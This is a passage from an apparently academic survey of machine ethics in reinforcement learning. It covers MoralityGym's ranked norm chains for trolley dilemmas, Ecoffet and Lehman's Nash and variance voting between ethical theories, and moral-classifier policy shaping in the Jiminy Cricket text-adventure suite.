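Here $\beta$ is the smallest difference in a norm's score that the researchers want to treat as significant. If $\beta$ is 0.01 and the chain has two norms, the lower one has weight 1 and the higher one has weight (1 + 1)/0.01 = 200. An improvement of 0.01 on the higher norm then adds 2 to the weighted total, while the lower norm can add at most 1.

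In PushOrSwitch, one norm prohibits personal harm, which means harming someone by pushing them, and another prohibits deaths in general. The researchers divide the number of deaths by 5 to get a value between 0 and 1. If the agent flips the switch, it harms nobody by pushing, so it scores 1 on personal harm, and two deaths give it 1 − 2/5 = 0.6 on minimising harm. With personal harm first, the metric is (200 × 1 + 1 × 0.6)/201, or about 0.998. The same calculation gives the other values:

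| Option | Deaths | Score for avoiding personal harm | Score for minimising harm | Metric with personal harm first | Metric with minimising harm first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Flip the switch | 2 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.998 | 0.602 |
| Push the person | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.004 | 0.796 |

The correct action depends on the order of the norms. The agent should flip the switch if the norm against personal harm comes first, and push if minimising harm does. It could not work out which order is right from anything it learned about trolleys.

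The metric ranks options well but gives an odd impression of how far apart they are. When avoiding personal harm comes first, an agent that lets five people die scores 0.995, only 0.003 less than one that saves three of them without doing anything wrong itself. When minimising harm comes first, the best available option scores 0.796, because somebody always dies. An agent that allows needless deaths under one ordering can therefore score higher than an agent that makes the best available choice under the other.

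The priority of the higher norm is also less strict than it looks. Suppose a plan has a 0.4% chance of harming someone with a push but otherwise kills no one, and the alternative is to stand by while five people die. If the norm against personal harm ranks first, the plan's weighted total is about 0.996 × 200 + 1 = 200.2, which is higher than the 200 for standing by. If the chance of personal harm rises to 1%, the plan's total falls to about 199, and standing by scores higher. Someone who thinks we must never push people into danger might object to the first result, and almost anyone else might object to the second. The value of $\beta$ determines where the preference switches, although it looks like a technical setting.

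Rosen and colleagues tested four chains. The Utility chain minimises harm to humans first, then to animals, then to robots. The Dual-Process chain adds a prohibition on personal harm above each of these. It is named after a psychological theory that moral judgements come partly from quick emotional reactions and partly from slower weighing of consequences. The other two chains add a norm against harm to the agent itself, below the norms about humans and animals. The researchers defend these rankings with philosophical arguments and with evidence about how people think. The evidence about how people think is relevant if the goal is an agent whose priorities resemble ours, but it is weaker support for the claim that the priorities are correct, because people might be wrong to care less about animals.

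### What the agents learned

In the experiments, a network learned a policy that maps the list of observations to probabilities for the six actions. Rosen and colleagues trained three of the five agents with Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm that adjusts the policy in small steps towards higher expected reward. The first learned from the task reward alone. The second, PPO Shaped, learned from the task reward minus a multiple of the moral cost. The third, PPO-Lagrangian, used a penalty that adjusts during training to push the expected cost below a limit. The fourth agent used Constrained Policy Optimisation (CPO), which also maximises reward subject to a cost limit. The fifth acted at random, for comparison.

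The scores below are averages of the Morality Metric over the versions of each layout. They include only norms on which the available policies can differ.

| Chain and layout | PPO, task reward only | PPO-Lagrangian | CPO | PPO Shaped | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility, SwitchStandard (one lever, the classic case) | 0.037 | 0.024 | 0.890 | 0.935 | 0.265 |
| Utility, PushOrSwitch | 0.163 | 0.037 | 0.873 | 0.946 | 0.270 |
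| Utility, Switch7 (several levers) | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0.470 | 0.786 | 0.053 |
| Dual-Process, PushOrSwitch | 0.413 | 0.347 | 0.704 | 0.931 | 0.475 |
| Dual-Process with agent harm, PushOrSwitchSelfSacrifice | 0.192 | 0.625 | 0.849 | 0.996 | 0.956 |

PPO Shaped had the highest score in all 14 reported combinations of chain and layout, and CPO came second in 12. The agent trained on the task reward alone did worse than the random agent in 12. A random agent sometimes bumps into the lever and flips it, while a competent agent with no reward for flipping it walks past.

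In the last row's layout, the agent can also sacrifice itself, and the top relevant norm forbids harming someone with a push. The random agent probably scored 0.956 there by accident, because an agent that moves aimlessly will rarely push anybody at the critical moment. The agent trained only on the task reward scored 0.192, so it must have broken the top norm, which has nearly all the weight, in roughly four out of five episodes. Rosen and colleagues found that this agent was good at protecting itself and poor at protecting humans. That fits its reward, which includes −100 for a collision with the agent and nothing for a collision with anyone else. CPO and PPO Shaped protected humans and sacrificed themselves, as the chain requires.

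The researchers explain the failures only briefly, suggesting that PPO struggles to prioritise the most important moral considerations unless it has explicit constraints or a shaped reward. This is true almost by definition of the agent trained on the task reward, which had no incentive to consider the norms. But the suggestion does not explain why PPO-Lagrangian, which had a constraint, scored lower than that agent in six of the 14 combinations and the same in four.

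One possible cause is the cost limit, which the appendix gives as 0. Constrained methods look for the policy with the most reward among those that stay within the limit. In PushOrSwitch, somebody dies whatever the agent does, so every policy has some cost and exceeds the limit. Methods designed to choose among harmless policies are a poor fit for dilemmas, which have none. But the limit cannot be the full explanation, because CPO had the same one and did much better.

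Both CPO and PPO Shaped tended to satisfy the top norms at the expense of the lower ones, and the weights may help explain why. In PushOrSwitch, if personal harm ranks first, each death is counted once, and the moral cost is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, then doing nothing has a cost of 1/201 and flipping the switch has a cost of 0.4/201, a difference of about 0.003. According to the appendix, PPO Shaped subtracts 50 times the cost from its reward, so saving three people raises the reward by about 0.15. Two extra steps lower it by 0.2, even with the smaller step penalty and before discounting. An agent trained this way might learn never to push anyone, yet still not take the extra steps needed to save three lives.

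The success of PPO Shaped suggests that the benchmark does not separate judging from optimising. PPO Shaped combines the task and the norms into a single number and maximises it, and the chain that determines its moral cost in training also determines its score in the evaluation. It was the best at learning a ranking written into its reward, which is useful, but the benchmark provides no evidence that it acts for a reason, even in the functional sense. The constrained methods did less well, although they are more like the reason-based robot from the introduction, which rules out actions before it compares rewards.

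### What a small world leaves out

In a real emergency, a person would not know whether the bystander's body could stop the trolley, and some people who refuse to push may doubt that it would. MoralityGym removes this doubt, which helps researchers isolate the aversion to pushing. But an agent trained there learns that pushing people under trolleys always saves the others, and it would be dangerous for a robot to act on that anywhere else.

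A world that contains only types and quantities also leaves out relationships. We usually think that parents owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that a railway worker has duties on the track that a passer-by does not. Rosen and colleagues acknowledge that their framework omits emotion, personal development and social context, and that flipping a switch and pushing a person also differ in causality and responsibility. They model one causal norm, that the agent's personal action must not cause harm, and leave others to future work.

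The agent also never has to notice that it faces a moral question. MoralityGym supplies the morally relevant facts, whereas an actual delivery robot would have to work out from its sensors that a shape on the pavement was someone in need of help. Every episode contains a dilemma, and almost everything the agent observes matters to it. Adding a few episodes with empty tracks could test whether a trained agent still runs to the lever.

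In return, researchers can control the scenario. They can replace five humans with five robots, keep everything else the same, and see whether the agent changes course. They can repeat a scenario as often as they like, and the evaluation runs each policy for 100 episodes by default. They can also calculate the best option for a given chain, so if an agent scores badly, they know it failed to follow that standard. In a real emergency, it could be hard to tell whether the agent had made a mistake or disagreed with us.

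The answers are known because every norm in a chain must have a different force, which settles each conflict before the agent encounters it. Rosen and colleagues recognise that this excludes tragic dilemmas, in which conflicting norms have equal force. Their appendix, which suggests chains for several dozen dilemmas outside the benchmark, includes two examples. In Sophie's Choice, a mother must choose which of her children will die, and in place of a ranking the appendix states only that there is no morally acceptable choice. Sartre's student must either join the resistance or stay with his ailing mother, and the appendix lists both duties without ranking them. We arguably want judgement most in cases like these. Instead of fixing one ranking, a designer could let several ethical theories vote on what to do, as other researchers have done in four trolley gridworlds.

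### Are gridworlds too simple?

Swoboda and Lauwaert (2024), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?*, argue that moral gridworlds are too simple and support only narrow ethical questions. Their example is Wu and Lin's Grab the Milk, in which an agent has to fetch milk without stepping on the babies scattered around the grid. They point out that philosophers do not spend much time debating whether it is permissible to step on babies. Swoboda and Lauwaert prefer text-based games, because language can describe a much wider and subtler range of situations.

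This objection is fair for Grab the Milk but less so for PushOrSwitch, which poses a question philosophers have debated for decades. An environment can also be useful even if its moral question is easy. Engineers may want to know whether a training method produces an agent that avoids the babies when the shortest route to the milk goes over them. If the agent fails there, nobody should trust it with anything harder, and the simple grid makes it easier to find out what went wrong. In a story, a change of wording can alter the characters' motives, the likely consequences and the tone at once, so it is harder to tell which of them affected the agent.

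Text games also reflect their designer's choices. In the games that Swoboda and Lauwaert recommend, someone has written the story and the player picks from a few options. But text can present a wider range of moral situations, including lies, betrayal or a debt of gratitude, and it is hard to see how a grid could represent these as more than another coloured square. Success in PushOrSwitch is therefore evidence about trade-offs between deaths and the means of causing them, but little evidence about honesty or loyalty.

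A deeper worry is that a world this simple gives an agent no incentive to reason. With three main outcomes and a million steps of practice, a network can learn which route earns the most reward without representing anything we would call a reason for taking it. A more complicated world would not necessarily help, since a network can memorise what works there too. One response is to keep the world small and change how the agent chooses, as Dargasz does with her robot on the bridge.

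Because MoralityGym's scenarios are configuration files, researchers can also change the test by moving the lever, swapping the groups on the two tracks or changing their sizes. Rosen and colleagues suggest using such variants to study how agents generalise. An agent that had only memorised the way to the lever would sometimes divert the trolley towards the larger group, while one that had learned to compare the groups would leave the lever alone whenever the smaller group was already in the trolley's path.

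## Trolley gridworlds in which ethical theories vote

MoralityGym's strict ranking of norms requires the designer to decide which norm comes first. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, assume that nobody can be certain about this, because philosophers and societies disagree about which ethical theory is correct. They trained agents to act on several theories at once in four gridworlds based on the trolley problem. The difficult part was deciding what an agent should do when the theories disagree.

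### Uncertainty about ethical theories

You can know exactly how many people a trolley will hit and still not know whether diverting it would be wrong. Philosophers call this moral uncertainty and describe it with credences, which are degrees of belief that add up to 1. Someone might have a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that leads to the most well-being, and 0.4 in a deontological theory, in which rules determine whether an act is right. In many deontological theories, causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it, while utilitarians usually see no difference.

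Each theory *i* has a choice-worthiness function $W_i(s,a,s')$, which measures how good it is, according to that theory, to take action *a* in state *s* and end up in state *s′*. Choice-worthiness works like a reward, except that the agent has one function for each theory. In these gridworlds, the utilitarian function is minus the number of people harmed, and the deontological function penalises only the wrongs the agent commits. The designer sets the credence in each theory in advance, perhaps after surveying the people affected.

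### Why adding up the numbers fails

The obvious approach is to multiply each theory's choice-worthiness by its credence and add up the results:

$$R(s,a,s') = \sum_i C_i W_i(s,a,s')$$

Philosophers call this maximising expected choice-worthiness. *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), a book by William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord, devotes a chapter to it. The sum *R* is an ordinary reward, so any reinforcement learning algorithm can maximise it.

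Suppose a trolley is heading for five people, and the agent can divert it towards one. The utilitarian numbers are −1 for diverting and −5 for doing nothing. The deontological numbers are −1 for diverting, because the agent would cause that harm, and 0 for doing nothing. With a credence of 0.5 in each theory, diverting scores 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × (−1) = −1 and doing nothing scores 0.5 × (−5) + 0.5 × 0 = −2.5, so the agent diverts the trolley.

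Multiplying the deontological numbers by ten makes the agent let the trolley hit five people, because diverting now scores −0.5 − 5 = −5.5 while doing nothing still scores −2.5. The deontological theory is no stricter than before, since −10 and 0 represent the same preference as −1 and 0. Yet the agent now diverts the trolley only if its credence in utilitarianism is above 71%, compared with 20% under the original numbers. Ecoffet and Lehman argue that there is no fact about which scale is correct, since the utilitarian scores count people harmed and the deontological scores measure how far the agent is to blame for the harm.

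They also mention Ord's suggestion of a different research programme, which would look for a common scale. Researchers could ask people whether lying is worse for a deontologist than five injuries are for a utilitarian, or infer the scale from what people think an agent should do at various credences. If this worked, the simple sum would be enough. But most of us would struggle to make that comparison between theories, so we would be uncertain about the scale as well as the theories.

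### Four trolley problems

In all four gridworlds, the trolley moves one cell to the right at each step. To divert it, the agent has to be standing on the switch when the trolley reaches the fork. The number of people on the main track, *X*, varies. Ecoffet and Lehman assigned these values:

| Gridworld | Event | Utilitarianism | Deontology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic | Trolley diverted into one person | −1 | −1 |
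| | Trolley hits *X* people | −*X* | 0 |
| Double | Agent pushes a large man in front of the trolley | −1 | −4 |
| | Trolley diverted into two people | −2 | −1 |
| | Trolley hits *X* people | −*X* | 0 |
| Guard | Agent lies to the guard | 0 | −0.5 |
| | Agent pushes the large man | −1 | −4 |
| | Trolley hits *X* people | −*X* | 0 |
| Doomsday | Trolley diverted into one person | −1 | −1 |
| | Trolley hits *X* people | −*X* | 0 |
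| | Agent triggers a doomsday event | −300 | −10 |

The classic problem is a plain conflict between reducing harm and not causing it. The double problem tests whether a method can find a compromise, because diverting the trolley is not the best option under either theory but is tolerable under both. The guard problem tests planning, because a guard protects the large man and the agent must lie to the guard before it can push the man. When it decides whether to lie, it therefore needs to know whether it will go on to push. The doomsday problem adds an action that both theories condemn, to test whether an option that neither theory favours can still change the decision.

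### Voting in place of adding

Because the theories had no common scale, Ecoffet and Lehman adopted a principle they call proportional say: a theory's influence should depend on its credence and not on the size of its numbers. This led them to voting, in which a program calculates numbers for each theory, multiplies them by the theory's credence, and selects the action with the highest total.

They first considered picking one theory at random, with a probability equal to its credence, and taking the action it rates highest. This never selects a compromise. If one theory rates three actions at 0, 99 and 100 and another rates them at 100, 99 and 0, the action that both rate at 99 is never chosen. The method is also dangerous when the agent makes many decisions. Suppose a theory with a credence of 0.1% favours shutting down the internet permanently. If the agent makes a fresh draw for each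 decision, the probability that it has shut down the internet after 1,000 decisions is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, are more open to using chance. They imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its credence, and they favour proportional chances voting, where an option's probability of winning is its share of the votes. Delegates of a theory with low credence can then bargain, because even a few votes carry some chance of success. But an agent that actually drew lots this way at every step could still run into the problem with the internet.

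#### Nash voting

In Nash voting, each theory has its own voting agent, trained by reinforcement learning to maximise choice-worthiness under that theory. All voting agents start the episode with the same budget. At every step, each agent casts a positive or negative vote for each available action, and the program subtracts the absolute size of these votes from the agent's budget. If the votes exceed the remaining budget, the program shrinks them to fit.

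The slides for Lehman and Ecoffet's *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* include an example of one round of Nash voting. A theory with a credence of 20% and a budget of 3.5 votes 1 for doing nothing and −2 for switching, which uses 3 and leaves 0.5. Another theory, with a credence of 80% and a budget of 2.1, votes −0.5 for doing nothing and 1 for switching, which uses 1.5 and leaves 0.6. The weighted totals are 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−0.5) = −0.2 for doing nothing and 0.2 × (−2) + 0.8 × 1 = 0.4 for switching, so the agent switches. Nash voting is named after the Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing strategy alone. Training aims at such an equilibrium between the voting agents, though it does not always find one.

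#### Variance voting

A trained voting agent, like a human voter, may exaggerate or bluff. Ecoffet and Lehman's other method avoids this by calculating the votes directly from each theory's preferences, which the designer already knows. It adapts a proposal by MacAskill, who had considered only single choices, to an agent that acts over many steps.

The method starts from $Q_i(s,a)$, the total future choice-worthiness that theory *i* can expect if the agent takes action *a* now and afterwards follows whatever compromise the theories reach. With *k* available actions, the vote is:

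$$V_i(s,a) = \frac{Q_i(s,a)-\mu_i(s)}{\sigma_i}, \qquad \mu_i(s) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_a Q_i(s,a)$$

$$\sigma_i^2 = \mathbb{E}_s\big[\operatorname{Var}_a Q_i(s,a)\big]$$

The vote measures how much better an action is than the average of the available actions, relative to how much is typically at stake for that theory. The variance $\sigma_i^2$ is the average squared difference between the Q-values in a state and $\mu_i(s)$, averaged over the states the agent encounters. Multiplying a theory's numbers by ten multiplies the top and the bottom of the fraction by ten, so the vote stays the same. The agent takes the action with the highest $\sum_i C_i V_i(s,a)$.

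Ecoffet and Lehman call the training algorithm Variance-SARSA. It goes through these steps:

1. At the start of each episode, the program picks random credences.
2. In each state, a network estimates every theory's Q-values at those credences. The program turns them into votes and selects the winning action, or occasionally a random one.
3. The agent acts, arrives in a new state *s′*, and selects its next action *a′* in the same way.
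4. For each theory, the program moves $Q_i(s,a)$ towards $W_i + \gamma_i Q_i(s',a')$. It also moves an estimate of $\sigma_i^2$ towards the spread of Q-values it has just observed.

Since the agent has practised with many different credences, the designer can later change them without retraining it.

### The double trolley problem by hand

Suppose five people are always on the main track in the double problem, and treat the dilemma as a single choice between three actions. For utilitarianism, pushing is worth −1, diverting −2 and doing nothing −5. The mean is −2.67, so the three actions differ from it by 1.67, 0.67 and −2.33. The average of the squared differences is 2.89, and its square root gives a $\sigma$ of 1.70. The deontological values are −4, −1 and 0, with a mean of −1.67 and, as it happens, the same $\sigma$. With a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in deontology, the votes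 are:

| Action | Utilitarian vote | Deontological vote | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push the large man | 0.98 | −1.37 | 0.04 |
| Divert into two people | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Do nothing | −1.37 | 0.98 | −0.43 |

The agent diverts the trolley, although neither theory ranks that action first. It would do the same at any credence in utilitarianism between 25% and 75%. It pushes if the credence is above that range and does nothing if the credence is below it.

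Nash voting gives a different result with the same credences. Suppose each theory has a budget of 1 and the utilitarian side spends all of it in favour of pushing, for a weighted total of 0.6. The deontological side has only 0.4 after weighting, so it can reduce the lead by at most 0.4, whether it votes against pushing, for another action, or splits its budget between the two. Pushing therefore wins, and the utilitarian side has no reason to settle for diverting.

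### What the agents did

Ecoffet and Lehman varied the credences and the value of *X* and plotted what the trained agents did. In the classic problem, the Nash agent followed the theory with the higher credence, however many people were on the track. Each theory uses all its votes on the only decision there is, so the strength of its preference makes no difference. One exception is *X* = 1, where utilitarianism is indifferent. When the agent had to face two trolley problems on one voting budget, without knowing how many people would be at risk in the second, it sometimes saved votes from a minor first dilemma for a more serious one.

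The variance voting agent responded to the number of people at risk even in a single dilemma, because $\sigma$ is an average over cases with different values of *X*. With only two actions and a fixed *X*, each theory's votes would always be 1 and −1. If *X* is 3 half the time and 9 the other half, the utilitarian $\sigma$ is 2.92, and the utilitarian vote for diverting is 0.34 when three people are at risk and 1.37 when nine are. The deontological vote against diverting is always 1, so at equal credences the agent lets the trolley hit three people but diverts it from nine.

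Whether the agent saves the nine people therefore depends on what else happens in its world. If the cases with three people had 99 instead, the utilitarian $\sigma$ would rise to 34.8 and the vote for saving the nine would fall to 0.12, so the agent would let them be hit. This looks like the lack of moral robustness that Dargasz finds in agents with moral rewards, even though the method was meant to keep arbitrary numbers from determining the agent's choices.

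In the double problem, the variance voting agent diverted the trolley when the two credences were fairly similar, and it did so over a wider range of credences as *X* increased. Apart from minor artefacts, the Nash agent never diverted it. Ecoffet and Lehman then trained the voting agents without letting them know which theory they were competing against. The Nash agent now sometimes compromised, which supports their explanation that the voting agents had been exploiting exact knowledge of their opponents.

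The guard problem shows why the algorithm uses *a′*, the action that the agent will really take next. Ordinary Q-learning instead assumes that the next action will be the best one for the theory being evaluated. With five people on the track, lying to the guard therefore gets a value of −1 under utilitarianism, because pushing the man would save the five, while not lying gets −5. The vote for lying succeeds, but deontology may then win the vote on pushing, so the agent lies without pushing the man and the trolley hits all five. In the experiments this happened at many combinations of credence and *X*. With Variance-SARSA, the estimate for lying also falls to −5 if the agent is not going to push the man. Lying and not lying are then equal under utilitarianism, so the deontological objection to lying decides the vote. The Variance-SARSA and Nash agents almost never lied without pushing the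 man.

The doomsday problem shows that under variance voting, an option the agent would never choose can change its decision. With five people on the track again and a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism, the agent diverts the trolley, since the vote totals are 0.2 for diverting and −0.2 for doing nothing. Adding a doomsday option worth −300 to utilitarianism and −10 to deontology increases the utilitarian $\sigma$ from 2 to 140 and the deontological one from 0.5 to 4.5. The totals become 0.67 for diverting and 0.74 for doing nothing, so the agent lets the trolley hit the five people.

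One could delete any option that every theory ranks below another option. Ecoffet and Lehman reply that adding a third theory that prefers doomsday, even with a tiny credence, would bring the option back. The Nash agent did not have this problem, because its voting agents do not have to spend votes on an option that none of them supports.

| Property | Nash voting | Variance voting |
|---|---|---|
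| Considers how much is at stake | Not in a single dilemma, partly in a series | Yes |
| Finds compromises | Not when the voting agents know their opponents | Yes |
| Ignores irrelevant options | Yes, in the doomsday problem | No |
| Never chooses an action that all theories rank below another | Probably not guaranteed | Yes |

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that any voting system with both properties in the last two rows must let a single voter dictate every result, unless it leaves the outcome to chance. Ecoffet and Lehman therefore expect no method to be best everywhere. They suspect that Nash voting gives up the last property but have not proved it.

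The Nash results are also less reliable than they look in the table. Training often failed to settle, and the researchers chose the plots for unstable experiments by subjectively judging which best represented the equilibrium. Variance-SARSA was more stable, but they constructed an example in which it can never settle, because adopting either of two actions produces variances that strengthen the vote for the other. They suggested an algorithm that could choose each action half the time but did not test it.

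### Whose standards the agent applies

An agent that weighs two theories and finds an option acceptable under both seems closer to judging than one that follows a single reward. It keeps the theories' evaluations separate, so a researcher can see that the agent refused to push the large man because of the deontological vote. The delivery robot's reward was a single number, which didn't show how the robot prioritised the parcel against the injured person.

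But variance voting is similar to maximising an ordinary reward. Once the values of $\sigma_i$ have settled, subtracting the mean does not affect which action ranks first, so the agent takes the action with the highest $\sum_i (C_i/\sigma_i)Q_i(s,a)$. If the theories discount the future equally, an ordinary agent with the reward $\sum_i (C_i/\sigma_i)W_i$ would do the same. The method is the simple sum again, with an exchange rate that the agent learns during training. The designer does not choose this rate, and no moral argument supports it. In the classic problem with five people, before weighting by credence, causing one harm counts as much as four people being hit, and adding the doomsday option raises this to 31.

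The designer chose nearly everything else, including the theories, the −4 for pushing the large man and the credences. The agent arbitrates between the theories but cannot assess whether any of them is right, so it does not judge in the most demanding sense. It optimises outputs in the sense used here, since the designer fixes the measure even if training fills in some of its values. A person torn between two theories usually also tries to find out which is more plausible, whereas this agent would remain just as uncertain however many times it faced the same dilemma.

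In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) use philosophy to ask when we can call a reinforcement learning agent's behaviour moral. They do not discuss the voting agents, but parts of their analysis apply. They argue that a single moral reward function can represent only one kind of moral reason, whereas real reasons, such as a promise or a threat to someone's life, differ in kind, so using several functions is an improvement. They object to ranking the functions in a fixed order, because saving a drowning child outweighs a promise to meet a friend for dinner, but in other cases a promise may outweigh someone's welfare. Voting does better here because a theory's influence depends on what is at stake. However, utilitarianism and deontology are rival accounts of what all the reasons together require, and giving each a vote is not the same as recognising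 a promise as a reason.

Knoks and Slavkovik also discuss an earlier agent by Abel and colleagues that does not know whether it is ethical to bake three people a cake or to kill them, but can ask a companion. Its best policy is to ask first and then do whatever the answer favours. Knoks and Slavkovik point out that if the answer is killing, then killing is the morally right act by the agent's standard. The agent is therefore no safer than the person it asks, because it cannot criticise the answer.

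### Changing the credences

Later researchers have questioned whether a fixed set of credences and a vote are the right tools. In *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025), the people affected choose and rank the theories, and a higher theory takes priority over a lower one. In one example, a utilitarian theory favours stealing insulin and an absolutist one favours waiting. If the two have equal rank, the planner uses hypothetical retrospection instead of a vote. It judges a plan by how well one could defend it when looking back from its possible outcomes, and sets arguments based on each theory against one another. This could explain the agent's actions better than a table of votes, but people still supply the theories and their ranks.

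Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, build on this work and argue that credences should depend on the situation. They imagine a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital in a country under blockade. It can save an unconscious patient in one room or a stock of scarce insulin in another. The insulin might save more lives, but only if the blockade continues, and the robot lacks the time and computing power to predict that reliably. The initial credences are 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in deontology. When the robot evaluates saving the insulin, Szabo and Modgil therefore multiply the credence in utilitarianism by 0.1, which reduces it to 0.06. They then rescale the two credences to add up to 1, which gives 0.13 and 0.87. When the robot evaluates saving the patient, it can predict the result, so the credences stay at 0.6 and 0.4.

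When credences differ between actions, the robot can choose an action that every theory ranks lower. In another version of the example, one theory gives the insulin 1 and the patient 0, and a second gives them 4 and 3, so both rank the insulin higher. The credences in the two theories are 0.6 and 0.4 for the insulin, but 0.13 and 0.87 for the patient. The insulin scores 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.2 and the patient scores 0.13 × 0 + 0.87 × 3 = 2.61, so the robot saves the patient. Szabo and Modgil prove that this can happen with a broad class of methods. They compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses when the groups are combined, and argue that it is not necessarily a fault.

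It is hard to accept reducing a theory's credence because its prediction is unreliable. It would be more natural to change the prediction, for instance by giving the insulin a lower expected value. Utilitarianism itself might then favour the patient, and there would be no paradox. Reducing the credence treats doubt about the blockade as doubt about utilitarianism. It also requires somebody to choose the factor of 0.1.

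Ecoffet and Lehman kept the credences fixed, and they describe an agent that revises its own as an ambitious direction for future work. They suggest that an agent could simulate a world in which everyone follows a given theory, and lower its credence in that theory if the result is a catastrophe. They compare this to a familiar objection to simple forms of utilitarianism, which seem to justify killing a healthy hospital visitor so that the organs can save other patients, although hardly anyone would want to live in a world where that could happen. The agent would need a standard for recognising a catastrophe, which Ecoffet and Lehman say could be the theory's own or that of another theory serving as a common currency. With the theory's own standard, the test can catch only theories that fail by their own standards, and a theory used as the common currency would have to be exempt from the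 test.

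## Text games in which a moral classifier corrects the agent

Ecoffet and Lehman could write each theory's scores by hand because so little can happen in their gridworlds. In a text adventure, the player can rob a stranger, feed a piranha or burn money, and a designer cannot expect to score every such action in advance for every new game. Several researchers have therefore trained an agent to win the game and added a separate moral classifier, which lowers the value of any action it labels immoral.

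### Labelling 25 adventure games

*What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) introduced Jiminy Cricket, a suite of 25 text adventures by Infocom, a leading games company of the 1980s. The suite is named after the cricket who acts as Pinocchio's conscience. The player reads a description of a scene, types a command such as "open window", and scores points for solving puzzles. The games contain 1,838 locations and nearly 5,000 objects.

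Students learned the games' programming language and spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of source code, marking every line where something morally significant happens. Each label records whether the act is good or bad, whether it affects the agent or others, and how serious it is, from 1 to 3. Killing a person is a 3, theft a 2 and trespassing a 1. The students labelled an act as bad if something counts against it, even if something else might outweigh that, so the labels work like Guarini's contributory standards. An agent's immorality score is the sum of the seriousness ratings for its harm to others during an episode. Three thefts therefore count the same as two murders, although researchers can choose other weights.

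Two annotators who independently labelled 42 scenarios agreed on the full label 95% of the time, but they worked from the same list of examples. People without the list agree much less. Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives*, showed crowdworkers 210 labelled actions and the 15 turns before each. The workers agreed with the good or bad label 67% of the time and with the full label only 24% of the time. One likely reason is that labels in the source code don't depend on earlier events in the game, so breaking into a house is labelled bad whatever the player's reason. Given this disagreement, small differences in immorality scores mean little.

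The games sometimes reward immoral actions and fail to reward good ones. One awards points for gruesomely killing a lizard, and another gives no points for helping an old man. In walkthroughs by expert players, 17.2% of the actions that earn points are immoral. An agent that learns only from the score will learn to take some of these immoral actions.

### How the classifier corrects a choice

The player can type anything, so an agent first needs some sensible options. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted an agent called CALM, which uses a language model trained on records of people playing other text games. The model reads the latest text and proposes commands. A second network, trained by Q-learning with the game's points as the reward, estimates a Q-value for each command. The agent then picks a command at random with probability proportional to $e^{Q}$, so a command whose Q-value is 1 higher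 is about 2.7 times as likely to be picked.

The correction takes place just before this choice:

$$Q'(c,a) = Q(c,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{1}[f(a) > \tau]$$

Here *c* is the context (the recent text of the game), *a* is a proposed command, and *Q(c,a)* is the agent's estimate of the points that will follow. The classifier's score *f(a)* is higher for commands it rates as more immoral. The expression $\mathbb{1}[f(a) > \tau]$ is 1 if the score exceeds the threshold $\tau$, in which case the command counts as immoral, and 0 otherwise. The penalty $\gamma$, which is not the discount factor, is subtracted from *Q(c,a)* for immoral commands. The agent chooses commands using the corrected value *Q′(c,a)*. This technique is called policy shaping because it changes the policy directly.

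Suppose an agent meets a troll guarding a passage and a traveller asleep beside his bag. It can kill the troll, steal the bag or walk away. The table gives invented Q-values and classifier scores, and the values after three different corrections:

| Action | *f(a)* | No correction | γ = 2, τ = 0.39 | γ = 10, τ = 0.39 | γ = 10, τ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kill the troll | 0.9 | 12 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
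| Steal the bag | 0.5 | 9 | 7 | −1 | 9 |
| Walk away | 0.05 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Most likely action | | Kill | Kill | Walk away | Steal |

A penalty of $\gamma = 2$ is too small to matter, and the agent keeps killing the troll until $\gamma$ exceeds 8. At $\gamma = 10$ it usually walks away, but it still kills the troll about 12% of the time because it chooses partly at random. With the threshold raised to 0.6, the classifier no longer flags theft, so the agent steals.

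Hendrycks and colleagues used a penalty of 10, which they describe as effectively a ban, and a threshold of 0.39. They chose the threshold so that the classifier would wrongly flag 10% of acceptable commands in a test set. The classifier was a language model trained on everyday scenarios with moral labels, and it received each command as a short sentence such as "I kill the troll." It did not see the context, so that sentence got the same score whether the troll was asleep or swinging an axe.

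The correction also subtracts the same amount for theft as for killing, although the classifier scored them differently. Subtracting $\gamma f(a)$ instead would give 3 for killing, 4 for stealing and 3.5 for walking away in the example. Hendrycks and colleagues tried this and found that the agent behaved worse and made less progress than with the threshold. They attribute this to noise in the classifier's scores.

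### Changing the reward or the proposals instead

Reward shaping, as with PPO Shaped in MoralityGym, instead subtracts the penalty from the reward. The agent must learn the penalty by trial and error, as the delivery robot learned the value of stopping, whereas the classifier can discourage a murder the first time the agent considers one. But Hendrycks and colleagues point out that reward shaping can take an action's consequences into account, because the penalty comes after the action. Q-values also include later rewards, so the agent can learn to avoid a path that leads only to a murder. Policy shaping evaluates one command at a time, so it may let through every harmless step on that path.

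In *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior*, Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2021) compared adding a moral classifier's reward to the task reward with using the classifier to re-rank the agent's options at each step. Their classifier had learned from a children's comic strip in which one boy always behaves well and the other badly. They tested both approaches in three small text worlds. In one, the agent is a superhero who has to stop a bank robbery. It can beat an informant and shoot the robber, or take a longer route by doing the informant a favour and persuading the robber to surrender. Re-ranking worked better. They found the summed rewards hard to balance, because the agent may pursue one and neglect the other, or settle on a compromise that achieves neither.

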